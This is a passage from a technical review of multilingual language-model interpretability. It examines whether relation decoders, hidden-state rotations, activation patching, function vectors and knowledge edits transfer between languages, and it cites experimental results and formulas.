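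A low cosine similarity does not rule out transfer either, since the two states might differ only by a language offset, which a researcher could subtract. The best evidence for constant offsets comes from the model's output vectors, which Marinov and colleagues studied for 28 pairs of languages. They estimated each offset from all but one of the word pairs and tested it on the pair left out. For most language pairs, the difference between a word and its translation aligned more closely with the estimated offset than the difference between two random words did.

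They also tested these directions on hidden states from French and Spanish Wikipedia passages in Qwen3-4B. The two groups separated clearly along directions that involved French or Spanish, but overlapped along the direction from male to female words. The model predicts the next word from the states used in this test, so they have to indicate the language for it to predict "London" in one language and "Londres" in another. This is less necessary for a subject state in a middle layer.

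In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represented each language by the main directions of a model's hidden states across 1,200 passages in that language, instead of by a single direction. They then measured how much the model's state for an English question, such as one about the capital of Spain, overlapped with the directions for another language. In Llama-3.2-3B, greater overlap predicted that the model would fail to recall the fact in that other language, for every language tested. Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results except in Chinese.

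The researchers attribute this to interference between the components for the fact and the language. However, this study took its states from the last token of the question, as did Xiao and colleagues, who corrected theirs with a mean shift. None of these studies measured the offset between a subject's states in different languages. A researcher could measure it by checking how much of the difference between a country's English and French states remains after a mean shift.

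### Carrying country states between separate models

Two sets of hidden states that look dissimilar may still match after a change of coordinates, as Zhou and colleagues found for separately trained models. Their main experiments used models from the Goldfish family, which share a design (12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers) but no vocabulary, weights or training text. English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text, so accidental exposure to English is unlikely to explain the results.

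The researchers first compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 if sentences that have similar states in one model also have similar states in the other. Over 36 pairs of languages, CKA for translated sentences averaged 0.78 in the last layer, compared with 0.17 when the translations were shuffled. For individual words in the same sentences, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. Words therefore matched much less closely than sentences, though still well above the shuffled baseline, and a country's name is closer to a word than to a sentence.

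CKA rose with the amount of training text and was higher for languages with similar grammar. It was also high between five larger models from different research groups, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.18 after shuffling, so the similarity is not just a product of the Goldfish design.

To convert states from one model to another, Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation (or reflection) for each layer. If $x_i$ is the English model's state for a sentence and $y_i$ is the other model's state for its translation, the rotation is

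$$R = \underset{R^{\top}R = I}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \lVert R\,x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. We decompose $\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$ into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, as we did earlier for the pseudoinverse, and drop the stretching factors in $\Sigma$ to get $R = UV^{\top}$.

At layer 8, the error remaining after rotation was 79 to 93% as large as the target states for four target languages. But around 90% of this error lay outside the ten directions along which the target states varied most, and about 70% outside the top 50. This may be why the rotation works well despite the large error. A relation decoder might still fail, because a direction that varies little overall could distinguish one capital from another.

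The main experiment used 30 countries, which gave 870 combinations of one country in the prompt and another to copy. For example, the German model would complete "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" while the researchers replaced its state at "Frankreich" with the rotated English state of "Japan". They did this in every layer from a chosen starting point to the last. The German model's attention still had to carry the information to the end of the prompt. The patch succeeded if it raised the probability of the German name for Tokyo:

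$$\log p_{\text{patched}}(\text{Tokio}) - \log p_{\text{original}}(\text{Tokio}) > 0$$

By this measure, rotated states succeeded 66 to 85% of the time, as mentioned earlier, and states copied within the target model succeeded 76 to 98% of the time. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English states did worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unrotated state still acts as a coherent signal, but that the other model processes it in a systematically wrong way.

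The highest scores are a little inflated because the researchers chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. In German, rotated states succeeded in 85% of cases with the best starting layer and 80% with a fixed one. The table gives the German results for all seven relations with the fixed layer.

| Relation | Combinations | Copied within the German model | Rotated English state | Random vector |
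|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City to country | 870 | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Work to author | 132 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55% | 70% | 39% |

The rotation beat the random vectors on every relation, although it had been fitted to ordinary sentences, not to these facts. For continents it scored 53%, well above the 5% for random vectors. The results for composers and inventors come from too few combinations to show much, and the rotated states even outperformed the German model's own.

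A patch can count as successful without making the new capital the top prediction, for example if it raises "Tokio" from 1% to 2% while "Paris" stays at 90%. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem with an unrestricted linear map with an added vector. It often raised the probability of both capitals, and raised the original country's more, so they left this map out of the main results.

The English prompts also named the relation before the country, so the copied state of "Japan" could already reflect the word "capital". Copying the state from a prompt containing only the country's name would better test whether the two models represent the country alike.

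### Why a good alignment does not show sharing

These results do not show that a multilingual model has one representation of Germany. A rotation connects the separate models even though they share nothing, so a single model that kept its English and French knowledge entirely apart could pass the same test. Evidence of sharing requires the English states to work in French without a learned map, which failed between the separate models. In the earlier notation, the map $Q$ between the languages must be close to the identity, at least in the directions that the decoder reads. CKA cannot test this, because rotating one set of states does not change its value.

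*Double Trouble* (2026), a study of models with 310 million parameters, reports that two models can align closely on 3,000 common English words but differ on 1,000 other concepts. A map fitted to everyday vocabulary should therefore be tested separately on the names of countries. The study also finds that adding a second language to a model's training changes the relations between its English concepts, which is another reason not to generalise from separate models to a shared one.

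### A common space in which the items do not match

A model trained on both languages may not have matching states for matching items. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small transformers on two artificial languages with no tokens in common. Both languages described the same arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 112, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Training used 30% of the possible sums, and the researchers analysed 20 models that were at least 98% accurate on the rest.

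In models that had learned only addition, the researchers took the final hidden state for each sum and averaged the states by answer, so one average represented all the sums equal to 7, for example. In each language, eight directions out of 128 captured most of the differences between these averages. The two sets were nearly the same, with an overlap of 0.944 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions give 0.211). When the researchers removed one language's eight directions from the final state, accuracy in the other language fell by 99 percentage points.

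By many standards, this would count as a shared representation, but the state for 7 in one language did not resemble the state for 7 in the other. After the researchers subtracted each language's average, the cosine similarity between states for the same answer was 0.015. When they used one language's output vectors to read the other's states, they got the correct answer 1.1% of the time, about the same as guessing among 113 numbers.

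The reason is that addition does not determine which number is which. Suppose the second language swaps every number for its double, wrapping around after 112. Then $3 + 4 = 7$ becomes $6 + 8 = 14$, and every other sum also remains true. More generally, if $\sigma$ relabels the numbers being added and $\tau$ relabels the answers, the task stays the same whenever

$$\tau(a + b) = \sigma(a) + \sigma(b)$$

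for every $a$ and $b$. There are 12,656 such relabellings, and no answer stays in place under all of them. A model can therefore add perfectly in both languages without matching 7 to 7.

Other operations rule out some of the relabellings. In subtraction, $a - a = 0$ for every number, so zero can only correspond to zero. Taking the larger of two numbers fixes every number, because the result depends on their order. Doubling turns "the larger of 50 and 60 is 60" into "the larger of 100 and 7 is 7", which is false. Riemenschneider and Frank predicted that the models would align the numbers that the operations fix.

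To test whether alignment allows transfer, they trained a linear classifier to recognise a particular answer from one language's states, then applied it unchanged to the other language. The last two columns of the table give its accuracy in that other language, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Operations learned | Numbers fixed | Similarity of matching answers | Correct with the other language's output vectors | Classifier for 0 | Classifier for 1 |
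|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.015 | 1.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Addition, learned as two tasks | None | 0.003 | 1.2% | 49% | 52% |
| Subtraction | 0 | −0.008 | 1.8% | 84% | 50% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.039 | 1.2% | 86% | 51% |
| Addition and larger number | All | 0.843 | 12.5% | 76% | 74% |

The results largely follow the prediction. With subtraction, the classifier transferred for zero but not for one. With the larger-number task, it transferred for both. Learning addition a second time as a separate task made no difference, so the improvement came from the new relations rather than from extra training examples. The eight directions overlapped strongly in all five conditions, so the overlap alone could not have predicted which classifiers would transfer.

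The last row also shows that a high similarity score may not mean a decoder will transfer well. The other language's output vectors gave the right number in only 12.5% of cases, despite a cosine of 0.843. One possible cause is a language offset, which the cosine calculation removed but the output test did not. Choosing among 113 answers is also harder than deciding whether the answer is zero. A decoder for capitals must also choose among many answers, so even quite similar subject states might not be enough.

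The experiment compared the states of answers, not of subjects, in a model with a single layer. Real languages also provide more direct clues, such as translated texts and names with the same spelling. But the same ambiguity could arise with countries. If a model had learned only which capital belongs to which country, it could match Germany in one language with Japan in another, provided it also matched Berlin with Tokyo. Learning the countries' neighbours, currencies and languages would rule out more of these mismatches.

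Riemenschneider and Frank therefore expect alignment to be less reliable for rarely mentioned entities and for languages with less training text. An English decoder might then work on the French names for France and Germany but fail on the French name for Kazakhstan. Decoders for capitals already do worse on less familiar countries in English, so a test of this prediction would have to compare the French and English results country by country.

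## Whether the relation is applied in the same way across languages

Even if the model's states for "Germany" and "Allemagne" encode the capital in the same way, the model might get from that state to the answer differently in each language, and an English decoder would then fail on French prompts. The direct test is to apply a decoder fitted in one language, unchanged, to prompts in another, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have tried this with a decoder for a factual relation.

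### The nearest published experiments

Rahbar applied grammar classifiers unchanged across languages, but a classifier only has to separate two kinds of sentence. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) tested rotations, which are closer to decoders because they turn one vector into another. It fitted rotations for negation, conditionality and politeness in one language and scored them in others. The average transfer score was 0.79 for negation and 0.78 for conditionality, and most language pairs scored above 0.70. These rotations probably make a similar change to every sentence, whereas a decoder for capitals has to give a different answer for each country.

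Mazur (2025), in *Illuminating What Multilingual PLMs Know*, trained separate matrices for English, German and Russian on vectors from two older multilingual models, mBERT and mBART, to make the similarity between a subject and an object match their similarity in a model of a knowledge graph (a database of facts). With one way of extracting vectors from mBERT, the correlation on validation data was 0.81 for English, 0.77 for German and 0.83 for Russian. Because each matrix covered 200 relations at once, it could indicate that Vienna and Austria are closely related, but not which country Vienna is the capital of.

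### Separate decoders in eight languages

Xia and Kalita's method came closest to the test. They built decoders for English relations in GPT-J, then wrote prompts for Llama-7b in Czech, French, German, Hungarian, Portuguese, Serbian, Swedish and Turkish. Hungarian and Turkish form words by adding long series of endings, so they were useful for checking whether the English results depended on English having few endings.

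The researchers compared each full decoder with two reduced versions. The table's scores for plurals are averages over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

| Version | Output | Plural of a noun | Colour of a thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoder | $\beta Ws + b$ | 68% | 70% |
| Without the added vector | $Ws$ | 56% | 19% |
| Without the matrix | $s + b$ | – | 45% |

Removing $b$ lowered the score by 12 percentage points for plurals and 51 for colours. The English results in GPT-J had a similar pattern. Across 14 relations between word forms, faithfulness was 95% with $b$ and 90% without it, while for the other relations it was 61% and 40%. The matrix and $b$ therefore seem to play similar roles in several languages. This could easily happen without a shared map, because nearly every noun has its own plural, while a few colours cover most things.

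The 68% score for plurals is possible whether the languages share one map, use unrelated maps, or use maps that match only after alignment, because a decoder built from French prompts works in whatever coordinates the French states use.

The same eight sets of decoders could have provided a direct test. Christ and colleagues applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation, and the same design would work with languages in place of relations. Applying each language's decoder to subjects in the other seven languages would give 56 transfer scores per relation. Capitals would suit this test better than colours or plurals, and colours would be easier to interpret than plurals. Grass is green in every language, but a German plural decoder applied to the French "maison" (house) could reasonably return either "Häuser" or "maisons".

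### Copying the relation from an English prompt

Since there is no decoder to transfer, the best evidence on facts comes from transferring the model's own representation of the relation. Fierro and colleagues did this with activation patching in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. They copied the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt into the same position and layer of another prompt, then let the model continue from there. They repeated this at every layer, using only facts that the model recalled correctly.

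Each experiment kept either the language, the relation or the subject the same. The table gives an example of each, and its last column gives the answer that would show what the copied state contributed.

| Held the same | English prompt copied from | Prompt copied into | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin |
| Relation | France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin, in English |
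| Subject | France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París, in Spanish |

When both prompts were in English, copying states from a range of middle layers produced the answer "Berlin", which combined the relation from the copied state with the subject of the receiving prompt. Copying from later layers produced "Paris", because the copied state already contained the object. The relation therefore reached the last token before the object did, as Agarwal also found in newer models.

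When the prompts had the same relation but different languages and subjects, copying a state from the English prompt into the Spanish one often made the model answer with the English name "Berlin" instead of the Spanish "Berlín". The copied state determined the language of the answer, while the city still came from the Spanish prompt's subject, "Alemania". The opposite combination, "París", would have meant that the state carried the object but not its language, and it appeared in less than 9% of cases for every model and language. The output language therefore reached the last token before the object did.

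When the prompts shared a subject but differed in language and relation, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered "París". The copied state had changed the question from France's language to its capital, but the answer was still in Spanish. At those layers, the last token seems to hold the relation but not yet the output language, which it receives later from the Spanish words.

Both prompts here are about France, so "París" could also have appeared because the copied state contained the city in a form independent of language. If so, "París" should also have been common when the receiving prompt was about Germany, but it was rare. The conclusion about the order therefore depends on both experiments.

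The next table shows how often each informative answer appeared, leaving out three languages for which the decoder-only models knew very few facts.

| Language | "Berlin": XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 | "París": XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 34% | 22% | 18% | 42% | 1% |
| Vietnamese | 34% | 16% | 20% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Turkish | 16% | 25% | 26% | 36% | 57% | 3% |
| Russian | 51% | 64% | 36% | 65% | 62% | 6% |
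| Ukrainian | 21% | 63% | 32% | 17% | 66% | 4% |
| Korean | 47% | 76% | 32% | 41% | 71% | 2% |
| Arabic | 40% | 66% | 32% | 40% | 53% | 2% |

The rates vary widely and are not consistently higher for languages more similar to English, since Korean has higher rates than Spanish in both XGLM and EuroLLM. Some rates also come from small samples, such as the "París" figures for XGLM, which are based on only 35 pairs of prompts in Ukrainian and 46 in Korean. EuroLLM's rates in Vietnamese may be low because its training data did not include the language, but XGLM's did.

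The probability of the receiving prompt's original answer supports the same order. When the two prompts had the same relation, copying an English state in the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM barely lowered this probability and sometimes raised it. When the relations differed, the probability fell earlier and was close to zero by the middle of the network. A middle-layer state from an English prompt could therefore replace the state from a Spanish prompt about capitals only if the English prompt was also about capitals.

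### Why mT5 leaves the order unresolved

XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models, like GPT, in which one stack of layers processes the prompt and produces the answer. In mT5, an encoder processes the whole prompt first, and a separate decoder then generates the answer. (This decoder is a part of the model, not a relation decoder.)

For mT5, "París" appeared in at most 6% of cases in the table, and "French", the English name of the language, appeared in 8 to 12%. Neither result separates the relation from the output language. In the other experiments, the relation was present at the last token in about layers 15 to 21, and the output language arrived in about layers 15 to 19. If they arrive together, the researchers could not copy one without the other from any layer, which may explain these results.

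Fierro and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the design of the models. In a decoder-only model, the representations of the prompt change from layer to layer, so the last token may collect each piece of information when it is easiest to use. The decoder in mT5 has access to the same finished representations at every layer, so collecting information in stages would help it less. They do not conclude that mT5 combines relation and language in one representation, since two separate signals arriving at the same time would give the same result.

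The "Berlin" results in mT5 still show some transfer between languages. A state from an English prompt extracted the right object from a subject in another language in 20 to 36% of cases in the table. It remains unclear whether mT5 has a form of the relation that does not include the output language.

### Why a shared signal does not imply a shared matrix

Other evidence suggests that languages share part of the processing of a relation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to identify 3,000 neurons for each relation in a seven-billion-parameter model. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy on the relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested (German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese). In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model that had learned a relation from English prompts could apply it to questions in other languages,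 as long as the names stayed in English.

The neuron results are also consistent with the paper's explanation, that the model converts French questions into an English form. Damage to English recall would then also damage French recall. The results show that the languages depend on some of the same neurons, but not that these neurons do the same thing to every subject state.

Among the results on facts, the "Berlin" answers come closest to unchanged transfer across languages. The model extracted the right city from a Spanish subject using a last-token state formed by English words. But it did so with all the non-linear steps in the rest of the network. A relation decoder is a linear approximation of those steps, measured around English subjects, so it can fail on Spanish or French subjects even if the full network succeeds.

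A small example shows how. Suppose that a subject state has three coordinates, $x$, $y$ and $m$. English names hold the code for the capital in $x$ and have $m = 0$. French names hold it in $y$ and have $m = 1$. The relation signal $q$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a capital and 0 otherwise, and the model computes

$$o = q\left[(1 - m)x + my\right]$$

With $q = 1$, the output is correct in both languages, $x$ for an English name and $y$ for a French one. A patching experiment that copied $q$ from an English prompt into a French one would still produce the correct output, and would show a fully shared relation signal.

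An English decoder depends on how the output changes with each coordinate, measured at English names:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x} = q(1 - m) = 1 \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial y} = qm = 0$$

The decoder gives $y$ no weight, so it cannot read the capital from a French name. A decoder built from French names would give $x$ no weight and $y$ a weight of 1. The two languages have different matrices even though they use the same signal and the same formula.

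Real models may be much less extreme. If the subject states of the two languages are close together, the approximation around English names should also hold for French ones. But patching at the last token cannot show this, because the model still processes the subject with its full network. The matrix can also differ between languages because the final state has to encode "Londres" in French and "London" in English.

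The copied state may correspond more closely to $b$ than to $W$, because it contains the relation and eventually the output language, which are both the same for every subject in a set of English prompts about capitals. In the tests by Rohweder and colleagues, $b$ determined much of the choice between a capital and a largest city. The patching results could therefore show only that English and French share some of what $b$ contains, and not whether they share $W$.

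### Function vectors in translation and emotion classification

Fierro and colleagues describe the state at the last token as a function vector, a vector that makes a model carry out a task on whatever input is in the prompt. Researchers usually compute function vectors from many prompts instead of copying a single state. Each prompt in the first set contains examples of the task, such as English words with their French translations. A second set has the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer show the task.

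The next step is to find the attention heads that carry the task. For each head, researchers replace its output on a shuffled prompt with its average output on correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They then add up the average outputs of the best heads:

$$v = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}_h$ is the average output of head $h$. Adding $v$ to a hidden state should make the model do the task without any examples.

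In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for translation from English into French, German or Spanish. They tested each vector on 120 English words with translations in ten languages, using Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. A vector computed from one language pair also raised the rank of the correct translation in the other languages, most effectively in the middle layers. For "password", one vector raised the probability of the Italian "parola" in Gemma by 11 percentage points, although none of the vectors came from Italian examples.

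The vectors for the three language pairs also shared eight of their ten best heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Removing the vector's direction from the hidden states lowered the rank of the correct translations in several languages, but changed accuracy on general tests by only one or two percentage points.

These results measure the correct word's rank, not whether the model translated correctly. As Laiyk and colleagues note, a word that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement but is still far from being the model's answer. The starting rank also matters. The biggest gains were in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct word began much lower.

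The source word was always in English, so the experiment tests whether one signal can produce answers in several languages. For a decoder to transfer unchanged, it must instead work when the subject itself changes, as from "Germany" to "Allemagne". The model may also work in a different order when translating than when recalling facts. Fierro and colleagues point out that the model determined the relation first in their experiments on facts, but the output language first in an earlier patching study of translation by Dumas and colleagues.

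*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changed the language of the input. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to identify which of six emotions a sentence expressed, and a sentence could express several or none. The researchers computed a function vector from examples in one language and tested it on sentences in that language and four others, with no examples in the prompt.

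They used an ordinary prompt and one that mixed irrelevant labels, such as colours and nations, with the emotions. The table shows Qwen3-8B's F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the true labels that it found.

| Language of the sentences | Ordinary prompt: no vector | English vector | Own-language vector | Irrelevant labels: no vector | English vector | Own-language vector |
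|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 0.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| German | 16.9 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 0.5 | 38.2 | 35.6 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 8.0 | 51.8 | 54.0 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 1.8 | 58.9 | 64.6 |

The English vector worked nearly as well as each language's own vector, and slightly better for German. The vectors from different languages were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. These similarities may be a little misleading, because Xue and colleagues selected the heads on a separate task and summed the outputs of the same heads for every language. If those heads have a large average output on any task, that would also make the vectors similar. Comparing them with vectors for unrelated tasks would show how much of the similarity is specific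 to emotions.

The transfer scores are more convincing, but part of the improvement comes from getting the model to give the right kind of answer. In one English example with irrelevant labels, the model answered "yellow" without the function vector and "fear" with it. A function vector for capitals might likewise make cities in general more likely. To answer "Berlin", the model would still have to get the right city from the subject's hidden state.

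This is also the main limit on what function vectors can show about relation decoders. A function vector is the same for every subject, as $b$ is. If it works in several languages, the model can respond to the same instruction in each of them. The English matrix could still fail in the other languages, because the model uses its own later layers to carry out the instruction in each language, as in the example with $x$ and $y$.

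### Applying an English edit in a French prompt

A better test would use the English decoder to change a French subject state. The causality score already measures such edits within English, so the only change would be to make the edit in a French prompt.

For example, a researcher could use the English matrix and final states in the earlier formula, $\Delta s = W_A^{\dagger}(o'_A - o_A)$, to compute the edit that turns Germany into the United Kingdom, then add $\Delta s$ to the state of "Allemagne" in "La capitale de l'Allemagne est". If the model answered "Londres" instead of "Berlin", an edit computed from English would have affected how the model recalls a fact in French.

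Such an edit has an advantage over testing the decoder's predictions. With the earlier conversions from English to French, $Q$ for subject states and $P$ for final states, the edit changes the French final state by approximately

$$W_B\,\Delta s = P\,W_A Q^{-1} W_A^{\dagger}(o'_A - o_A)$$

The change needed to go from "Berlin" to "Londres" is $P(o'_A - o_A)$. If $Q$ is the identity, the edit supplies nearly this change, because $W_AW_A^{\dagger}$ leaves the directions that the pseudoinverse keeps unchanged. This is true even if $P$ is very different from the identity, because the model itself produces the French word. The edit therefore tests whether the languages share the directions that identify the capital in the subject state, without requiring an English decoder to produce French answers.

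The result should be compared with those of three other edits. Replacing the state of "Allemagne" with that of "Royaume-Uni" gives an upper limit on how well an edit can work, and an edit computed from a French decoder shows how well the method works within French. If both succeed and the English edit fails, the English decoder probably uses different directions from the French one. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how easily any disturbance changes the answer.

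A successful edit would not prove that the English and French matrices are the same, because an edit can work if it moves the French state far enough along a few important directions, even if the English matrix misses others.

### Editing a fact in English and testing it in other languages

The nearest published experiments change a model's weights instead of one hidden state. They use knowledge editing, which makes a model give a new answer to a question, such as a different capital for Germany. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of English edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

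One of their methods, ROME, treats the last matrix of an MLP as a memory. Call this matrix $M$. For the last token of "Germany", the earlier part of the MLP produces a vector $k_1$, called the key, and the layer adds $Mk_1$ to the hidden state. ROME first searches for a value $v_1$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes $M$ so that the key produces $v_1$, with as little effect as possible on other keys. At "Germany", the edit adds the difference

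$$r_1 = v_1 - Mk_1$$

If "Deutschland" has the key $k_2$, the same edit adds $\alpha r_1$ to its state, where

$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which directions the keys of ordinary text occupy. If the two names have the same key, $\alpha$ is 1 and the whole edit carries over. If $\alpha$ is 0, the edit has no effect on the state of "Deutschland" at that layer.

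The vector $\alpha r_1$ may also have the wrong direction. Let $r_2$ be the difference that ROME would have added if the researchers had made the edit in German. It has a part parallel to the English difference, $\gamma r_1$, and a perpendicular part, $r_2^{\perp}$. The gap between the German edit and what the English edit supplies is then

$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1 \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

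No value of $\alpha$ can remove the perpendicular part.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, a set of true facts to be replaced with false ones. AlphaEdit is a related method that changes several layers and restricts the edits to directions that existing keys use little. An edit succeeds if the new answer is then more probable than the old one. The last two columns describe ROME edits at layer 20.

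| Test language | Success: AlphaEdit | Success: ROME | Share of the edit carried over ($\alpha$) | Relative size of the perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 51% | 1 | 0 |
| German | 90% | 73% | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 59% | 50% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Urdu | 54% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 58% | 34% | 0.09 | 0.97 |

With AlphaEdit, success rates are clearly lower in the other three languages than in English and German. With ROME, English edits surprisingly succeeded more often in German than in English. This may be due to how success was measured, because if the model did not know the original fact in German, the new answer could have had a higher probability than the original one even before the edit. The success rates would be easier to interpret alongside the same measure for the unedited model.

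The small values of $\alpha$ show that a weight edit often has little effect when the subject's name is in another language. An edit added directly to a French subject state would not have this problem, because it does not need a key. Weight edits could therefore fail across languages even if decoder edits worked.

The perpendicular part is more relevant to decoders, because ROME and a decoder edit both add a vector to the subject's last token. It remained large, at 0.77 to 0.80, even when Verma and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each of 82 facts. They also trained several kinds of model to predict the other language's difference, $r_2$, from the English one, but these models explained less than 4% of its variation.

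The English direction might still work in German. ROME finds each value by searching for any vector that produces the new answer, and many different vectors might do so. Two searches can therefore end in different directions even if both results would work in either language. Verma and colleagues attribute the poor predictions partly to differences in the search and in how confident the model was before the edit. The size of the gap also correlated only weakly with how much worse an English edit did than one made in the test language (rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22).

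They also trained layers 16 to 25 to give matching subjects similar hidden states across languages. This raised $\alpha$ to 0.86 for German and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for the other languages, but the perpendicular part stayed about the same size. ROME's success rate rose from 47 to 59% in Urdu and from 34 to 40% in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell from 73 to 61% in German. The training also lowered accuracy on a test of language understanding by four to eight percentage points, so some of these changes may be side effects.

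Verma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out shared representations, partly because these methods may edit different layers from the ones the model uses to retrieve a fact. Their experiment would be more informative about decoders if it also added the English difference $r_1$ at full strength to the state of "Deutschland", without going through the key. If the model then gave the new answer in German, the perpendicular part would mostly reflect how ROME searches for its values. If $r_1$ failed while $r_2$ succeeded, German recall would seem to depend on different directions, and edits computed from an English decoder would probably fail in German too.

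## How the answer gets its language, and where recall fails

A decoder built from English prompts may return "London" where the model answers "Londres". How to interpret this mismatch depends partly on how the model produces the French word, including whether it first represents the answer in another form.

### A late change of language

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for such a form using KLAR, a new dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations. Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the object comes last in every language. They scored the whole answer, not just its first token. In Chinese, for example, BLOOM placed the Vinson Massif, which is in Antarctica, in South America. The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token, so a first-token test would have marked the answer correct.

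The researchers studied LLaMA2-7B, whose training text is about 90% English, and BLOOM-560M, whose training text is 31% English. At each layer, they applied the output layer to the last token's state, a method called the logit lens, and recorded the correct answer's rank in both the prompt's language and English. In LLaMA2, both ranks began to improve sharply around layer 12. At layer 28 of 32, they diverged, with the rank in the prompt's language still improving and the English rank worsening. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, the same changes came at layers 15 and 19.

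The similarity between hidden states changed at about the same points. For the same fact in English and another language, cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell in the last ones. Wang and colleagues also compared prompts about different facts and found that those about different relations became less alike from about layer 9. From layer 12 in LLaMA2, "the capital of Canada" in one language also became less similar to "the capital of Spain" in another, but the same fact in two languages stayed close until layer 28. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation and then the object in a form that the languages largely share. These comparisons do not show that the subject states match, because they all use the last token.

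The researchers then examined facts that a model recalled in English but not in another language. The correct answer again rose through the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it only near the end. For example, when a Spanish prompt asked for the capital of the Netherlands, the English "Amsterdam" scored well in LLaMA2's upper layers, but the model answered "La Haya" (The Hague). Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the change of language. But "La Haya" is a different Dutch city, not a mistranslation of "Amsterdam", so the last layers may also add associations that can outweigh the answer from the middle layers.

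### A linear shortcut through the last layers

To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues adapted the Jacobian method that Hernandez and colleagues used for relation decoders. Their linear shortcut predicts the final state $h_N$ from the last token's state at a late layer $n$:

$$f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b \approx h_N$$

Unlike a relation decoder, which starts from the subject's token and covers one relation, the shortcut starts from the last token and covers all 20 relations in one language. The researchers estimated it from 25 correctly answered prompts per relation. It worked best from layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 in BLOOM, so it replaces only the last layer or two.

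| Method | Accuracy, LLaMA2 | Accuracy, BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the same number of facts | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Translating the top token from a late layer | 13.9% | 15.7% |

The shortcut also raised consistency between languages, from 70 to 76% in LLaMA2 and from 54 to 60% in BLOOM. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ for each language to maximise accuracy and tested the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts used to build it.

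Accuracy also rose in English, from 81 to 85% in LLaMA2 and from 47 to 58% in BLOOM. Answers to English prompts don't need to be translated from English, so better translation cannot be the whole explanation. The added vector $b$ may also favour suitable answers in general, as it does in relation decoders. This would help most when there are few possible answers, and BLOOM's largest gain was for continents, from 19 to 56%.

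The results suggest that a linear map can approximate the last one or two layers of the network within each language. This makes it more plausible that a linear conversion, like $P$ and $u$ in the earlier formulas, could turn a decoder's English output into French. But those layers are a small part of what a relation decoder replaces, and no one has fitted a conversion between the final states of two languages for this purpose.

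### Separating recall errors from translation errors

*Paths Not Taken* describes two ways a model can fail. It may not find the fact at all, or it may find the answer in English but not produce it in the prompt's language. The study used 477 facts in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish). The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency and the instrument a musician plays. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, answered only 21% of the non-English prompts correctly.

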